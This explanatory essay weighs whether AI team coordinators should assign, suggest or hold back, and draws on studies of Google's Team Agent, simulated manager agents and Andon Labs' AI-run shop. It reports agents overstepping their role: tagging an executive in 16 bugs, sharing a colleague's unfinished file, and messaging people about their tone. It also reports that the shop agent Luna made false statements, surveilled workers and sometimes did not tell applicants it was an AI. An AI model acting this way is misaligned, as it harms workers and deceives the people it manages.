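A change in Kentucky law shows how little pressure this takes. Judges could already hear whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. From June 2011, the state also recommended release without payment for everyone rated low or moderate risk. The risk calculation didn't change. A judge who disagreed only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court officer on the phone.

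*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that an algorithm's recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk threshold. Albright argues that the recommendation changed who would take the blame, since the judge could point to it if a released defendant committed a crime.

Judges often went against the advice. Before the change, about a third of defendants had received lenient bail. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about half in total, so judges still demanded money in roughly half the cases where the state advised against it. But judges had legal authority and long experience of using it, so they had more of both than a junior engineer deciding whether to follow a suggestion.

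Blame can lead people to follow a suggestion they believe is wrong. Suppose the coordinator's plan has a 30% chance of failing and Maya's own plan has a 20% chance. Suppose also that she would get one unit of blame if the coordinator's plan failed and two if her own did. Her expected blame is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 if she follows the coordinator's plan and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 if she follows her own. She will follow the worse plan to protect herself, and the team will never learn that she had a better one.

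Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, found this kind of pressure in interviews with 16 American workers who regularly used AI or rule-based decision systems. They describe three roles for such systems:

- An assistant advises a worker who makes the final decision. Doctors described diagnostic software this way.
- An arbiter makes a decision that a worker has to explain to someone else. Bank staff described software that approved or rejected loans.
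- A manager directs work, or makes recommendations that people are expected to follow. Examples included staff scheduling and recruitment software.

The recruitment software only made recommendations, yet Lee and colleagues class it as a manager. A recruiting director told them that the software's recommendation had become the starting point, that anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the team, and that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". The director was describing pressure from colleagues, which would remain even if nobody trusted the software. People may also accept a machine's advice because they trust it too much.

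When this happens, the system gains authority over a decision while a person remains accountable for it. At first, the recruiting director makes the decision with the software's advice. Colleagues then come to expect the recommended candidate, so the director departs from the recommendation less often. Before long the software is in effect choosing whom to hire, but the director will presumably still have to answer for a bad hire.

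Lee and colleagues call this gap "accountability-authority asymmetry" and found it most clearly among the bank staff. One banker pointed out that rejected customers ask the banker for an explanation, not the system, because the banker is sitting in front of them. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed medical bills or natural disasters. The managers thought the software hadn't accounted for this, but they had few ways to add the information or change the result. An AI coordinator could put Maya in the same position if it moved her off Tom's release and left her to tell him why.

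The interviews can't show how often people come to expect workers to follow suggestions. Lee and colleagues counted a recommendation system as a manager because people expected workers to follow it and to justify any departure, so this was true of every recommendation system in that category by definition. Only five of the 16 people interviewed worked with such systems. Each role also came mostly from one industry, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the software from the effect of working in a hospital or a bank. The interviews took place in 2024 or earlier, before agents like Claude Tag joined team chats.

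### Keeping a suggestion optional

Supporters of suggestion can reply that whether suggestions become orders depends on how a company sets up the coordinator and how managers use its output. Four safeguards follow from the cases above, although nobody has tested them together.

A coordinator can offer several options, for example by writing that Maya knows the module, Tom has asked to learn it and Ines is free first. Then nobody has to argue against a single recommendation. Some of the doctors whom Lee and colleagues interviewed wanted to see alternatives for a similar reason. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) lists as an open question whether several suggestions help workers feel that they keep the "final say". But longer messages take more time to read, which matters when the coordinator judges whether a suggestion is worth the interruption.

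The company can avoid keeping records that count against people who decline work. The coordinator needs to track whether a bug has an owner, but Maya's manager doesn't need a list of everything she has turned down. Keeping no record is difficult, though, because refusals help the coordinator make better suggestions. If Maya declines every card bug, a good coordinator should stop offering them to her. It could use her refusals for that purpose and keep them out of performance reviews, but she would have to trust the company to keep the two separate. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (2026) gives her some reason for doubt, arguing that online labour platforms continually adapt to workers' resistance, which can leave workers with less room to act.

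People also need to see how the coordinator distributes work over time. One crew member at a chain told Lee and colleagues that the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar, and wondered if that person was faster. Explaining a single shift wouldn't have answered the question. A monthly count of who was offered which kinds of ticket would show whether Ines keeps getting the refunds. People could also use it to work out fairly easily who keeps declining them, so a team has to decide how much detail to publish.

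Finally, workers need a way to challenge recurring decisions together. Lee and colleagues recommend this, along with regular contact between colleagues and managers. The same crew member said that people talked to each other much less once the system had taken over scheduling, and that talking was how they would previously have sorted out a complaint. A software team might hold a regular meeting where the engineers can change the coordinator's instructions, since a button for rejecting one suggestion wouldn't let them challenge recurring decisions together.

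Even with all four safeguards, some tasks will go unclaimed. A supply chain analyst complained to Lee and colleagues that when people ignore the system and do their own thing, "it breaks everything for everyone else". A team that relies on suggestions therefore needs to agree in advance how to handle unclaimed tasks. Members could take turns, or a human lead could assign whatever is left on Friday.

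It could also ask people to give something in return for a choice of tasks. *If You Love Your Agents, Set Them Free* presents a theoretical model of an online platform where workers can pay a fee for some say over their tasks. With the right fee, the platform does at least as well as it would by assigning everything, and workers are often better off too. A team wouldn't charge its engineers money, but it could agree that anyone who passes on the refunds takes the next dull ticket. Ines could then decline without giving a reason, and the customers would still get their refunds.

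## The case for staying out until asked or trusted

Even a suggestion takes the team's time and attention, because people have to read it, think about it and usually reply. Supporters of abstention conclude that a coordinator should stay out of a team's decisions until someone asks for its help or it has shown that its contributions are worth the interruption.

Much of a team's coordination is tacit, meaning people do it without putting it into words. When the saved-card bug appears in the channel, Tom might react with an eyes emoji to show that he is looking at it. Maya sees the emoji and goes back to her dashboard. Ines knows that Tom asks for help within an hour if he is stuck, so she puts off starting anything long. An agent that doesn't understand these signals would conclude that nobody is working on the bug. Michael Weiss's *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a set of design patterns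 for working with AI, recommends giving an AI system little autonomy or initiative while the knowledge a task needs is still tacit.

An uninvited proposal also obliges people to respond. If the agent asks whether Maya could take the bug, Tom has to explain that he already has it, and Maya has to decide whether ignoring the question would look rude. Supporters add that a team that settles its own work keeps the habit of doing so. If the agent always asks who will take a bug, the engineers may stop asking each other. Research on self-managing teams is also relevant to this claim about habit.

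### Google's Team Agent

The best evidence on what happens when an agent doesn't stay out comes from Google. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied Team Agent, which has its own account and can work in a team's chats, documents, code and bug tracker much as a colleague would. People can tag it with a request, but it also acts unasked. It files bugs that come up in conversation, schedules meetings, starts documents to capture a brainstorm, and privately messages people about their tone. Its developers told it to be friendly and sociable.

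More than 20 teams at one large technology company used Team Agent over five months, and it produced more than 11,000 responses. That is about five per team per working day, if every team used it throughout. Each team member signed a consent form before the agent joined. Anyone could hide a message, document or bug from it by tagging the item #NoAgent.

In June and July 2026, three of the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 of the teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven of the users were software engineers, and the rest were researchers or programme or product managers. The interviewers chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent. Some had used it for five months, and four for only a week. Team Agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but they didn't recruit participants or analyse the interviews, and they saw only the findings and anonymous quotations.

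The interviews show how an agent can disrupt a team, but not how often it does. The researchers didn't measure how people's behaviour changed, and they had no comparison group of teams without the agent. People remember annoying incidents better than uneventful ones, and a few failures among 11,000 responses could still be a good record. The company's staff were also unusually keen to experiment with AI, so employees elsewhere might be less patient.

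### A meeting that someone has to refuse

One participant's colleagues were having a lively discussion when Team Agent said that two of them seemed to want to talk about different things and asked if they would like to meet. The participant said they were "doing fine discussing right here in the chat". People were adding points of view, and the agent had mistaken a healthy debate for a conflict.

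Another participant pointed out that such an offer creates a "social obligation". Once the agent suggests that two colleagues meet, one of them has to turn the other down, even though neither wanted the meeting. Refusing is awkward because the other colleague sees it.

Asking permission may not solve this problem. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 571 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation with an AI tool that either helped at their request, offered help and waited for an answer, or produced a draft without asking. Participants rated how much the help threatened their sense of competence. The average rating was 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the unrequested draft. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, so waiting for an answer did not make the help noticeably less threatening.

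The effects were small, and people may react differently to real help than to a story about it. In an earlier experiment with 761 workers, Harari and Amir found that unrequested help was about as threatening from a human colleague as from an AI, so people seem to dislike unrequested help from either.

### The vice-president in 16 bugs

Team Agent tagged one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. It apparently treated an executive present in the team's workspace as someone who handled the team's bugs. Tagging someone requests their attention, so it is closer to assigning them work than the offer of a meeting was.

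A developer could prevent a repeat with a single instruction not to tag executives. But teams have many unwritten rules, and Qadri and colleagues describe the agent breaking several others. It treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, so it left many comments about contradictions between documents when some were just older versions. Developers arrived the next day to a pile of notifications, which one participant said "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning".

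Another participant had an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the agent posted the link to everyone. The agent had permission to open the file, but the participant wasn't ready to show it to anyone. People usually discover rules like these only when someone breaks them, so a team can't write them all down before the agent arrives.

### When people assume the agent has it

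A participant described people going quiet because Team Agent had replied to a request for help. Colleagues "assume someone is handling it, but really it's the agent", the participant said, "and they're not helping me at all".

The participant called this a "bystander effect", the psychological term for people's tendency to help less often as the number of witnesses grows, partly because each witness feels less responsible. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) reports that the effect is most common when a situation is ambiguous and not physically dangerous, which describes most requests in a work chat.

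A premature reply from the agent could make a human response less likely. Suppose each of the eight engineers has a 25% chance of responding to the saved-card bug, independently of the others. The chance that nobody responds is then 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10. If the agent posts "Looking into this" and each engineer's chance falls to 10%, the chance that nobody responds rises to 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, about four times as high. That is acceptable only if the agent can fix the bug.

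Even an emoji from the agent may confuse people. Another participant explained that people use emoji to show they have seen or dealt with a message, so colleagues tried to work out what a reaction from Team Agent meant.

### Retreat to private chats

Some participants moved their conversations to places where Team Agent couldn't read them. One used separate chats for sensitive matters such as hiring, and another did so to keep a sense of autonomy. A third speculated that their team had been using its main chat less since the agent joined, and compared the agent to "big brother".

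Private messages about tone made this worse. The agent took one person's sarcastic joke seriously and objected to its language and mood. Another participant felt a "need to be super positive all the time" to avoid complaints from the agent. A coordinator doesn't have to coach people this way, so an agent that only tracked tasks might drive fewer people away.

However, the participant who mentioned "big brother" was worried about being observed, and an agent that reads everything would still observe people even if it never posted. For these participants, the agent would have to stay out of some channels altogether. If they move to private chats instead, the coordinator and colleagues outside those chats lose information about who is doing what.

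### People who wanted more from the agent

Other participants wanted Team Agent to be more assertive. One wanted it to nudge collaborators about unfinished tasks. Another hoped it would challenge people as a good technical programme manager does, and didn't want it to be "really deferential". A participant whose work had drifted from the team's plan was glad the agent sent a private message about it.

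Two successes show more clearly what a team would lose if its agent stayed out. In one team, a design document that an engineer had posted in a chat was lost for a month, until a technical lead asked Team Agent about design documents. The agent found the document, and the lead approved it. In another team, the agent found an obscure bug by a route that a participant thought "no human would have possibly tried".

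The document supports the view that an agent should wait to be asked, because the lead had asked for it. The bug counts against that view, since nobody had asked the agent to look for it. The participant who praised that discovery also complained that similar unprompted activity had "polluted" the team's documents. Turning the behaviour off would have kept the documents cleaner but left the bug undiscovered, at least for a while.

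Participants disagreed even about similar interventions. One appreciated Team Agent's proposal to turn a long exchange into a meeting, though a similar offer had annoyed people elsewhere. Another approved when the agent asked two people who were dominating a 1,500-member channel to continue in a side thread. These interventions may have been more welcome because the conversations had become a nuisance to others.

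### Earned autonomy

Several participants wanted the agent to earn its autonomy, doing more unasked only as it proved reliable. One participant compared this to giving a junior employee easy tasks, then harder ones once the employee does those well. Team Agent had done the reverse. In another participant's words, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space".

Some teams improvised a trial period. One treated the agent as a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks inside the team's own chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. Another confined it to what a participant called a "walled garden". Another participant recommended letting the agent act unasked only after people trusted it to follow explicit instructions. Qadri and colleagues recommend building such a progression into the agent so that teams don't have to invent their own.

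UC Today's *Claude Tag Lands in Slack* reports that Anthropic similarly tells teams to leave Claude Tag's ambient mode off until they understand how the agent behaves.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a more formal version, in which an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. The agent starts by only observing, and a person has to authorise its first step up. Each later step requires evidence that the agent performs that skill well, plus a person's recorded approval. If quality falls, the system immediately and automatically reduces the agent's autonomy for that skill. An agent could then file bugs unasked but still need permission to propose meetings.

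People already extend trust as they gain experience with coding agents. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, The Decoder reports. Experienced users also interrupted it more, at about 9% of steps instead of 5%, which suggests that they were still paying attention. But people who distrusted the tool may have stopped using it, which would also raise the 40% figure. The finding also may not apply to teams, because a programmer working alone usually suffers from the agent's mistakes directly, while in a team channel the person who lets the agent tag people may not be the one who gets the notifications.

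Earned autonomy is harder with AI than with new employees because AI systems' abilities are so uneven, a pattern researchers call "jagged". One participant noted that an agent can be great at debugging and "still get all the social norms wrong", a combination that is rare in people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI capabilities vary widely among tasks and contexts, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a system that is good on average can fail at a task that closely resembles one it does well. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people's intuitions about how AI performance carries over from one task to another are "dramatically off the mark".

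If a new engineer wrote careful bug reports, Maya's manager could reasonably infer that the engineer won't tag the vice-president 16 times. The same inference about an agent is unsafe, so the team needs a track record for each kind of action, and building one takes time. An agent that has proposed 20 meetings without a bad one could still have a failure rate of nearly 14%, since an agent with that rate would propose 20 good meetings in a row about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

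Starting with explicit requests also doesn't test whether the agent knows when to volunteer information, which is an important skill. When Maya asks the agent who last changed the card module, the team learns only whether its answer is right, because Maya chose when to ask.

### Knowing when to speak

In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this skill separately. They had 89 people chat in groups of two to four about research topics or plans for a trip or event. Afterwards, participants wrote factual messages that could have helped their group, such as one giving a bus fare. Everyone in the group then marked the best moment for each message and the range of acceptable moments, or said that it shouldn't appear at all. This produced 1,091 judgements about 384 messages.

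The researchers then replayed the conversations one turn at a time to 15 AI models, which had to decide after each turn whether to post the message.

| Who chose the moment | Matched someone's ideal moment | Within someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| People outside the group, deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Models, after reading the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |

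When deciding live, the models were too early for everyone in the group 46.4% of the time and too late for everyone only 1%. People outside the group were too early 39.7% of the time, so live timing is hard for humans too. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched someone's ideal moment for 32.8% of messages, more than the average person did.

The models' written reasoning suggests why they posted too soon. In 92.8% of the cases where a model decided to post, the reasoning included an argument that the message was relevant to the current point in the conversation. In only 0.14% did it include explicit consideration of waiting for a better moment.

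Even a fairly patient agent will often speak too early if it has to decide after every message. If the right moment is 20 messages away and the agent has a 3% chance of wrongly speaking after each one, the chance that it speaks too soon is about 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰).

The experiment gives less support to the view that an agent should say nothing. In 96% of their judgements, participants wanted the message to appear somewhere. They didn't object to well-timed facts, though an agent's own contributions might be less welcome, because members of the group had written these messages to be useful.

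A different approach is to tell the agent which problems are worth an interruption. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists eight, including a discussion that goes in circles, a constraint that everyone has forgotten, and a plan with no owner or deadline. The agent interrupts only if it finds one of these problems and nobody is already dealing with it.

With these instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replied on 39.3% of the turns where the researchers' labels called for silence, down from 100% without them. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the original setup asked the model for its next message without offering silence as an option.

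The instructed agent also stayed silent on more than a quarter of the turns labeled as ones where it should speak. An AI judge considered most of those silences acceptable and rated only 4.7% of all turns with that label as harmful misses. The large gap between the labels and the judge's ratings shows how hard it is to determine the right amount of silence.

People's tastes differ as well. In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025), some testers found a selective agent too passive, and others found a talkative one overwhelming. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) found that people accepted a meeting agent more readily when it asked them questions during the meeting, partly because this made them feel more in control. A coordinator might therefore ask Tom whether he is handling the bug before proposing anyone to fix it.

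Interruptions are also less disruptive in writing than in speech. *Jarvis* (2026), which presents an agent that talks in group conversations, points out that people can skim a chat message, put it off or ignore it. An agent in Slack can therefore speak somewhat more often than one on a video call.

### The cost of silence

Waiting to be asked has its own side effects. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 18 pairs of people hold video-call discussions with an AI agent called Lisa. In one arrangement, Lisa could speak at any time. In another, the pair had to invite Lisa in, and in a third, each person could consult Lisa only in a private room.

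When Lisa was part of the discussion, people gave it turns out of politeness, especially during lulls. When Lisa could join only if invited, most pairs invited it early and left it in for the rest of the discussion, so their control made little difference. People who consulted Lisa privately used it more deliberately, but some asked it for arguments to defeat their partner. They also tended to miss Lisa's attempts to steer them, because its advice seemed to confirm what they already thought. In a shared discussion, both people could notice and challenge what it said.

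A team may also make worse decisions if nobody asks for a fact that the agent could have found. Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, asked groups of four or five baseball fans to predict games. Half the groups had an agent that searched the web and posted relevant facts unasked. Groups with the agent picked the winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60% for groups without it. The agent had no detectable effect on predictions of total runs, which people were bad at anyway.

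Three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, a company that develops such agents. The 16-point gain barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The participants were strangers recruited online, so they had no established ways of working for the agent to disrupt. The agent contributed facts and never told anyone what to do.

People wrote 0.66 messages a minute with or without the baseball agent, so it doesn't seem to have made them talk less. But *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that people talked less in teams with an AI member than in all-human teams. That AI took over one of the team's piloting roles, whereas the baseball agent only added information. An agent that takes over part of the job may therefore reduce conversation more than one that supplies information.

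An agent's silence does the most harm when nobody else acts. Even with no agent present, eight engineers can each assume that another will take on the saved-card bug, while customers can't pay. In the earlier calculation, this happened about one time in ten when the agent sent no message.

A coordinator could wait half an hour and, if nobody has replied or reacted, ask whether anyone is working on the bug. If engineers who respond do so within that time, the coordinator would stay silent nine times in ten, and the team would lose half an hour in the remaining case. That is too long if every saved card is failing, so the wait should be shorter when a delay would do more harm.

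## Whether current models are able to direct people well

A coordinator that assigns work has to be right more often than one that only suggests it, because people can decline a suggestion but will carry out many mistaken assignments. The case for assigning work therefore depends on the agent planning well, remembering the rules it is supposed to apply and noticing what people are doing. If it schedules the test of the card fix before the fix, forgets that the team promised Ines a week without refunds, or misses that Tom has been stuck since Tuesday, the engineers might do better to ignore it.

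Researchers have measured how well models plan in simulated projects. Most of the evidence on memory and noticing comes from a shop in San Francisco, where an AI agent manages human staff and recently recommended dismissing one of them.

### The Manager Agent proposal

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed design for the Autonomous Manager Agent, a coordinator that assigns work. A client gives the agent a goal, such as an updated quarterly report. The agent breaks the goal into tasks, gives them to people and other AI agents, tracks their progress and changes the plan when something goes wrong.

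The agent keeps its plan as a task graph, where each point is a task and an arrow from one task to another means the second has to wait for the first. The graph for the saved-card bug has four points (fix, test, refunds, dashboard) and one arrow, from the fix to the test. The agent can open a task's logs or read the messages about it. It can change the graph by adding, removing or splitting tasks and by drawing new arrows. It can also assign a task to a worker or send a worker a message. It has no action for offering a task, so it would have to make any suggestion in a message.

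Masters and colleagues want to move from a human "in the loop", who has to approve most important decisions, to a human "on the loop", who sets the goals and supervises while the agent handles the details. In the payments team, the lead would tell the agent that payments must work by Thursday and then get regular progress reports. The agent could assign the fix to Maya without the lead's approval, though the lead could step in and change the assignment.

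The formal model behind the proposal is a partially observable stochastic game. It is a game because the manager and the workers each make their own decisions and may want different things. It is stochastic because chance affects the results, such as how long a task takes. It is partially observable because nobody sees everything. For example, the manager sees the task graph and the chat history, but perhaps not the contents of a worker's document or how the client weighs cost against speed.

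Each player tries to maximize its total reward over time. The manager's reward rises when the project finishes quickly, cheaply and well, with each weighted by how much the client cares about it, and falls when somebody breaks a rule. A worker's reward may depend only on finishing their own tasks.

Masters and colleagues suggest aiming for an arrangement that is both a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player could do better by changing only their own behaviour, and Pareto-optimal, meaning no other arrangement would help one player without hurting another. A Nash equilibrium alone could still include bad habits. For example, Maya and Tom might both keep using an outdated testing tool because neither gains by switching alone, even though both would gain by switching together.

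Initiative hardly features in this model. Workers can complete their tasks and ask about unclear ones, but adding tasks is the manager's job. An engineer who thinks the card module needs a rewrite would have to persuade the manager to add it to the graph, and the manager's reward gives it no reason to agree unless the client values such ideas. Masters and colleagues propose making fairness part of the manager's goal, so that it doesn't keep giving the interesting work to the same people or to AI agents. They also see value in leaving people some tasks to learn from. But even a fair manager would still define the work it shares out.

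### Twenty simulated projects

Masters and colleagues tested how well a current model could manage a team by building a simulator with 20 projects, including a marketing campaign, an airline launch and a university accreditation. The workers were AI agents and simulated humans. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed the projects in three ways. One version reasoned about what to do at every step. Another assigned every task at the start and then left the workers alone. The third, included for comparison, had to take a randomly chosen type of action at each step. Each version managed each project five times and could take at most 100 actions.

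| How GPT-5 managed | Goal completion (higher is better) | Keeping to constraints (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random type of action at each step | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasoned about every step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigned everything at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that assigned everything and then did nothing else achieved the most. It was faster than the step-by-step manager in 16 of the 20 projects and saved 82.9 simulated hours on the marketing campaign. Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions "can sometimes be actively detrimental".

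The step-by-step manager was slow mainly because tasks had to wait for other tasks, especially ones that simulated humans were doing. A manager can easily cause such delays by adding too many dependencies to the task graph. Four people with one two-hour task each can finish in two hours if they all start at once, but they need eight if the manager decides that each task depends on the one before.

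This manager also completed 80% of the tasks on its graph but scored only 0.313 for reaching the goals. A coordinator can evidently finish most of its tasks without achieving what the client wanted, so a high completion rate is weak evidence that it directs people well.

Watching more closely did help with keeping to rules. In projects with many documents and audits, such as contract negotiations, the step-by-step manager scored 0.579 for keeping to constraints, compared with 0.419 for the one that assigned everything at the start. In projects such as product launches, assigning everything at the start had a large advantage in reaching the goal. A coordinator for the payments team might therefore do best to assign the bug and the refunds quickly and then leave people alone, but keep checking any change that needs the card company's sign-off.

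All three versions assigned work, so the experiment can't show whether suggesting tasks or letting workers pick their own would have worked better. The workers were simulated, so it also can't show how real people would react to a manager that keeps changing their tasks.

The scores are a poor guide to what today's best models can do, because GPT-5 dates from 2025 and models have improved a lot since. Masters and colleagues' comparison with an older model shows how much management style can change between models. GPT-4.1 mostly sent messages and checked on progress. GPT-5 split up tasks 14 times as often and added 26 times as many dependencies between them. It reached more of the goals but still caused delays, broke constraints and neglected the client. Newer models may well plan even better, but a manager that plans more also has more opportunities to make people wait.

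### Andon Market

Andon Market is a shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles, prints and games. Andon Labs, an AI research company, opened it in April 2026 to find out whether an AI agent could run a business with little human help. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It interviewed applicants by phone, sometimes made an offer after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes, and sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only if applicants asked.

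In *On Running a Real Business*, posted 13 days into the experiment, the agent Luna described making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. These included changing employees' schedules and ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards. Asked whether it could fire people, Luna said it technically could, but would try to work with them first.

A new human manager would probably not have made most of Luna's early mistakes. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on the shop floor.

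Luna's false statements and its surveillance of workers were more troubling. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, treats both as actual harms rather than potential ones.

Reports disagree about which model was in charge. The Next Web names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's coverage, names Claude Opus 4.8. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on 2 December, shows a tablet in the shop that describes Luna as Claude Fable 5.2. So the shop has changed models at least once while keeping the name Luna, and what its staff had learned about the old model's habits may not apply to the new one. A software team would face the same problem if it gave a coordinator more authority because of its good record and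 the vendor then replaced the model.

### The first dismissal

Six days before hiring staff, Luna wrote an employee handbook. According to TechFeed, under its rules three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and further lateness would lead to dismissal.

One employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, a worker is late three times in about four shifts. One day, when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The employee had also bought food for personal use on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

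The Next Web reports that Luna responded to some of this with warnings and extra training over several months, but it lost track of the handbook and took no further action. Andon Labs eventually asked it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit.

Luna found the handbook and recommended another warning. It went through the whole record and recommended dismissal only after somebody at Andon Labs pointed out that the employee had already received formal warnings. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) adds that Luna thought a person should have the conversation with the employee.

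Andon Labs announced on 14 August that, as far as it knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. That description gives Luna a lot of credit, given that the company started the review, supplied the fact that changed Luna's recommendation and made the final decision. The company's questions may also have hinted at the answer it expected. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* likewise reports that Luna moved from a warning to dismissal only after further prompting.

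It is therefore hard to say who decided that the employee should go. Masters and colleagues warn that an organisation may blame a worker for a failure that the whole system caused, which is known as the "moral crumple zone". In this case, people could easily blame the AI instead, for a decision that its owners had prompted and approved. If a coordinator moves Maya off a project, she should be able to find out whether someone asked it to.

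### An absent manager

Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. Luna overreached in some ways, but in this case it did too little. People usually worry about the opposite, that AI managers will push workers too hard.

Luna was generally lenient. An earlier report by Andon Labs covered both Luna and Mona, the agent that runs the company's café in Stockholm. TechFeed says the two approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warning for any of 27 unexcused late arrivals, presumably before Luna's warnings began. Approving everything can hurt workers as well as the business. Luna also approved a schedule in which somebody worked seven days a week, which may have broken California labour law.

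One employee told Pirate Wires that the shop was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". The employee wasn't upset by a colleague's dismissal, since the colleague had been unreliable, and worried more that the shop wasn't making money. Other workers, quoted in Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

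Luna's inaction didn't give the team more autonomy, because it didn't give anyone permission to decide things. The Next Web reports that two visitors from a hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something in June. Customers normally order by talking to Luna on a telephone in the shop, but Luna was offline. An employee was there but couldn't take cash, a card or any other payment, because nobody had authorised staff to do so. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with the shop, and their mugs arrived broken.

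Nobody was directing that employee, but they still had less freedom than a shop assistant with a strict human boss and a working till. The lack of direction also limited the other employees' freedom to respond to the lateness. Luna was responsible for enforcing the handbook, so they had no clear right to deal with their colleague themselves.

Neglect and abstention affect a team differently. When a coordinator abstains from deciding who fixes the saved-card bug, the engineers know that the decision is theirs. If the coordinator is supposed to assign every bug and forgets this one, the engineers may reasonably wait for an assignment that never comes. A team that lets an agent assign work can reduce this risk by agreeing that anyone may take a bug the agent hasn't assigned within, say, 15 minutes.

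### How much one shop can show

Andon Market shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they would happen elsewhere. Andon Labs called the dismissal "a single event". Luna had hired three people before then, and there was no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. The company also tests AI agents to find their weaknesses, so it may have let problems run longer than an ordinary owner would.

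The staff were also unusually well protected. Fortune (2026) reports that they are formally employed by Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. The company promised that no one's livelihood would depend on "an AI's judgment alone", then added "For now." Someone whose income depended on the agent's judgment might be far more anxious and much less willing to ignore its instructions. The shop employee's relaxed attitude is therefore weak evidence of how people would feel working under the same agent in an ordinary company.

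Those protections also limited the damage from the agent's mistakes. Petersson said Andon Labs would have stepped in if Luna had made an illegal or unethical decision. A company that copied the AI manager without the human review would take on more risk, and it might also run into legal limits on automated dismissal.

An agent can also observe a software team's work more directly than a shop's. Luna could check whether the shelves were tidy only through a camera, whereas a coordinator in Slack can read most of the work. But an agent with access to information may still fail to understand or use it. Luna had security cameras and its own handbook but didn't record most of the late arrivals, and Google's Team Agent misread its teams' unwritten rules even though it could read their chats and documents.

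### Seven models on the same case

Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal case with seven AI models, three times each, to check whether the decision depended on the model. TechFeed reports that four recommended dismissal every time, and that more capable models tended to do so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was an exception and never recommended it. Andon Labs did not explain why.

After someone online guessed that the much older GPT-4o would be too soft to fire anyone, the company tested that model too. GPT-4o recommended dismissal in 20% of runs. It was known for agreeing too readily with users, which may explain the result.

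Three runs are too few to rank the models. A model that recommends dismissal only 37% of the time would still recommend it in all three runs about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Dismissal also isn't obviously the right answer. A model that recommended the final warning and the two-week plan might just have been more patient, and some good human managers would have made the same recommendation. The replays do suggest that the choice of model can affect whether someone keeps their job, even when the facts and the rules stay the same.

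The comparison also leaves out the hardest part of the original case, which was noticing that the employee's record needed review. The models had to recommend what to do about an employee already under review, whereas Luna's main failure was not starting a review during months of lateness. A model that recommends dismissal every time in the comparison might be just as slow as Luna to notice the problem in a real shop.

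The search for a replacement gives better evidence on whether models notice problems. The leading applicant's history raised several concerns, including frequent changes of job. Luna still recommended hiring the applicant. In all 21 replays, the models did the same and interpreted the job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of what the previous employee had done, the models recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. They evidently understood why references matter but didn't apply that knowledge until a person prompted them.

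The reminder didn't have a lasting effect either. Luna couldn't reach any of the applicant's referees, but it arranged a paid trial shift and then again recommended hiring the applicant. The models did the same in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs finally required at least one successful reference check before any hire, and the applicant didn't get the job. Unlike in the dismissal case, these replays give little sign that a different model would have solved the problem.

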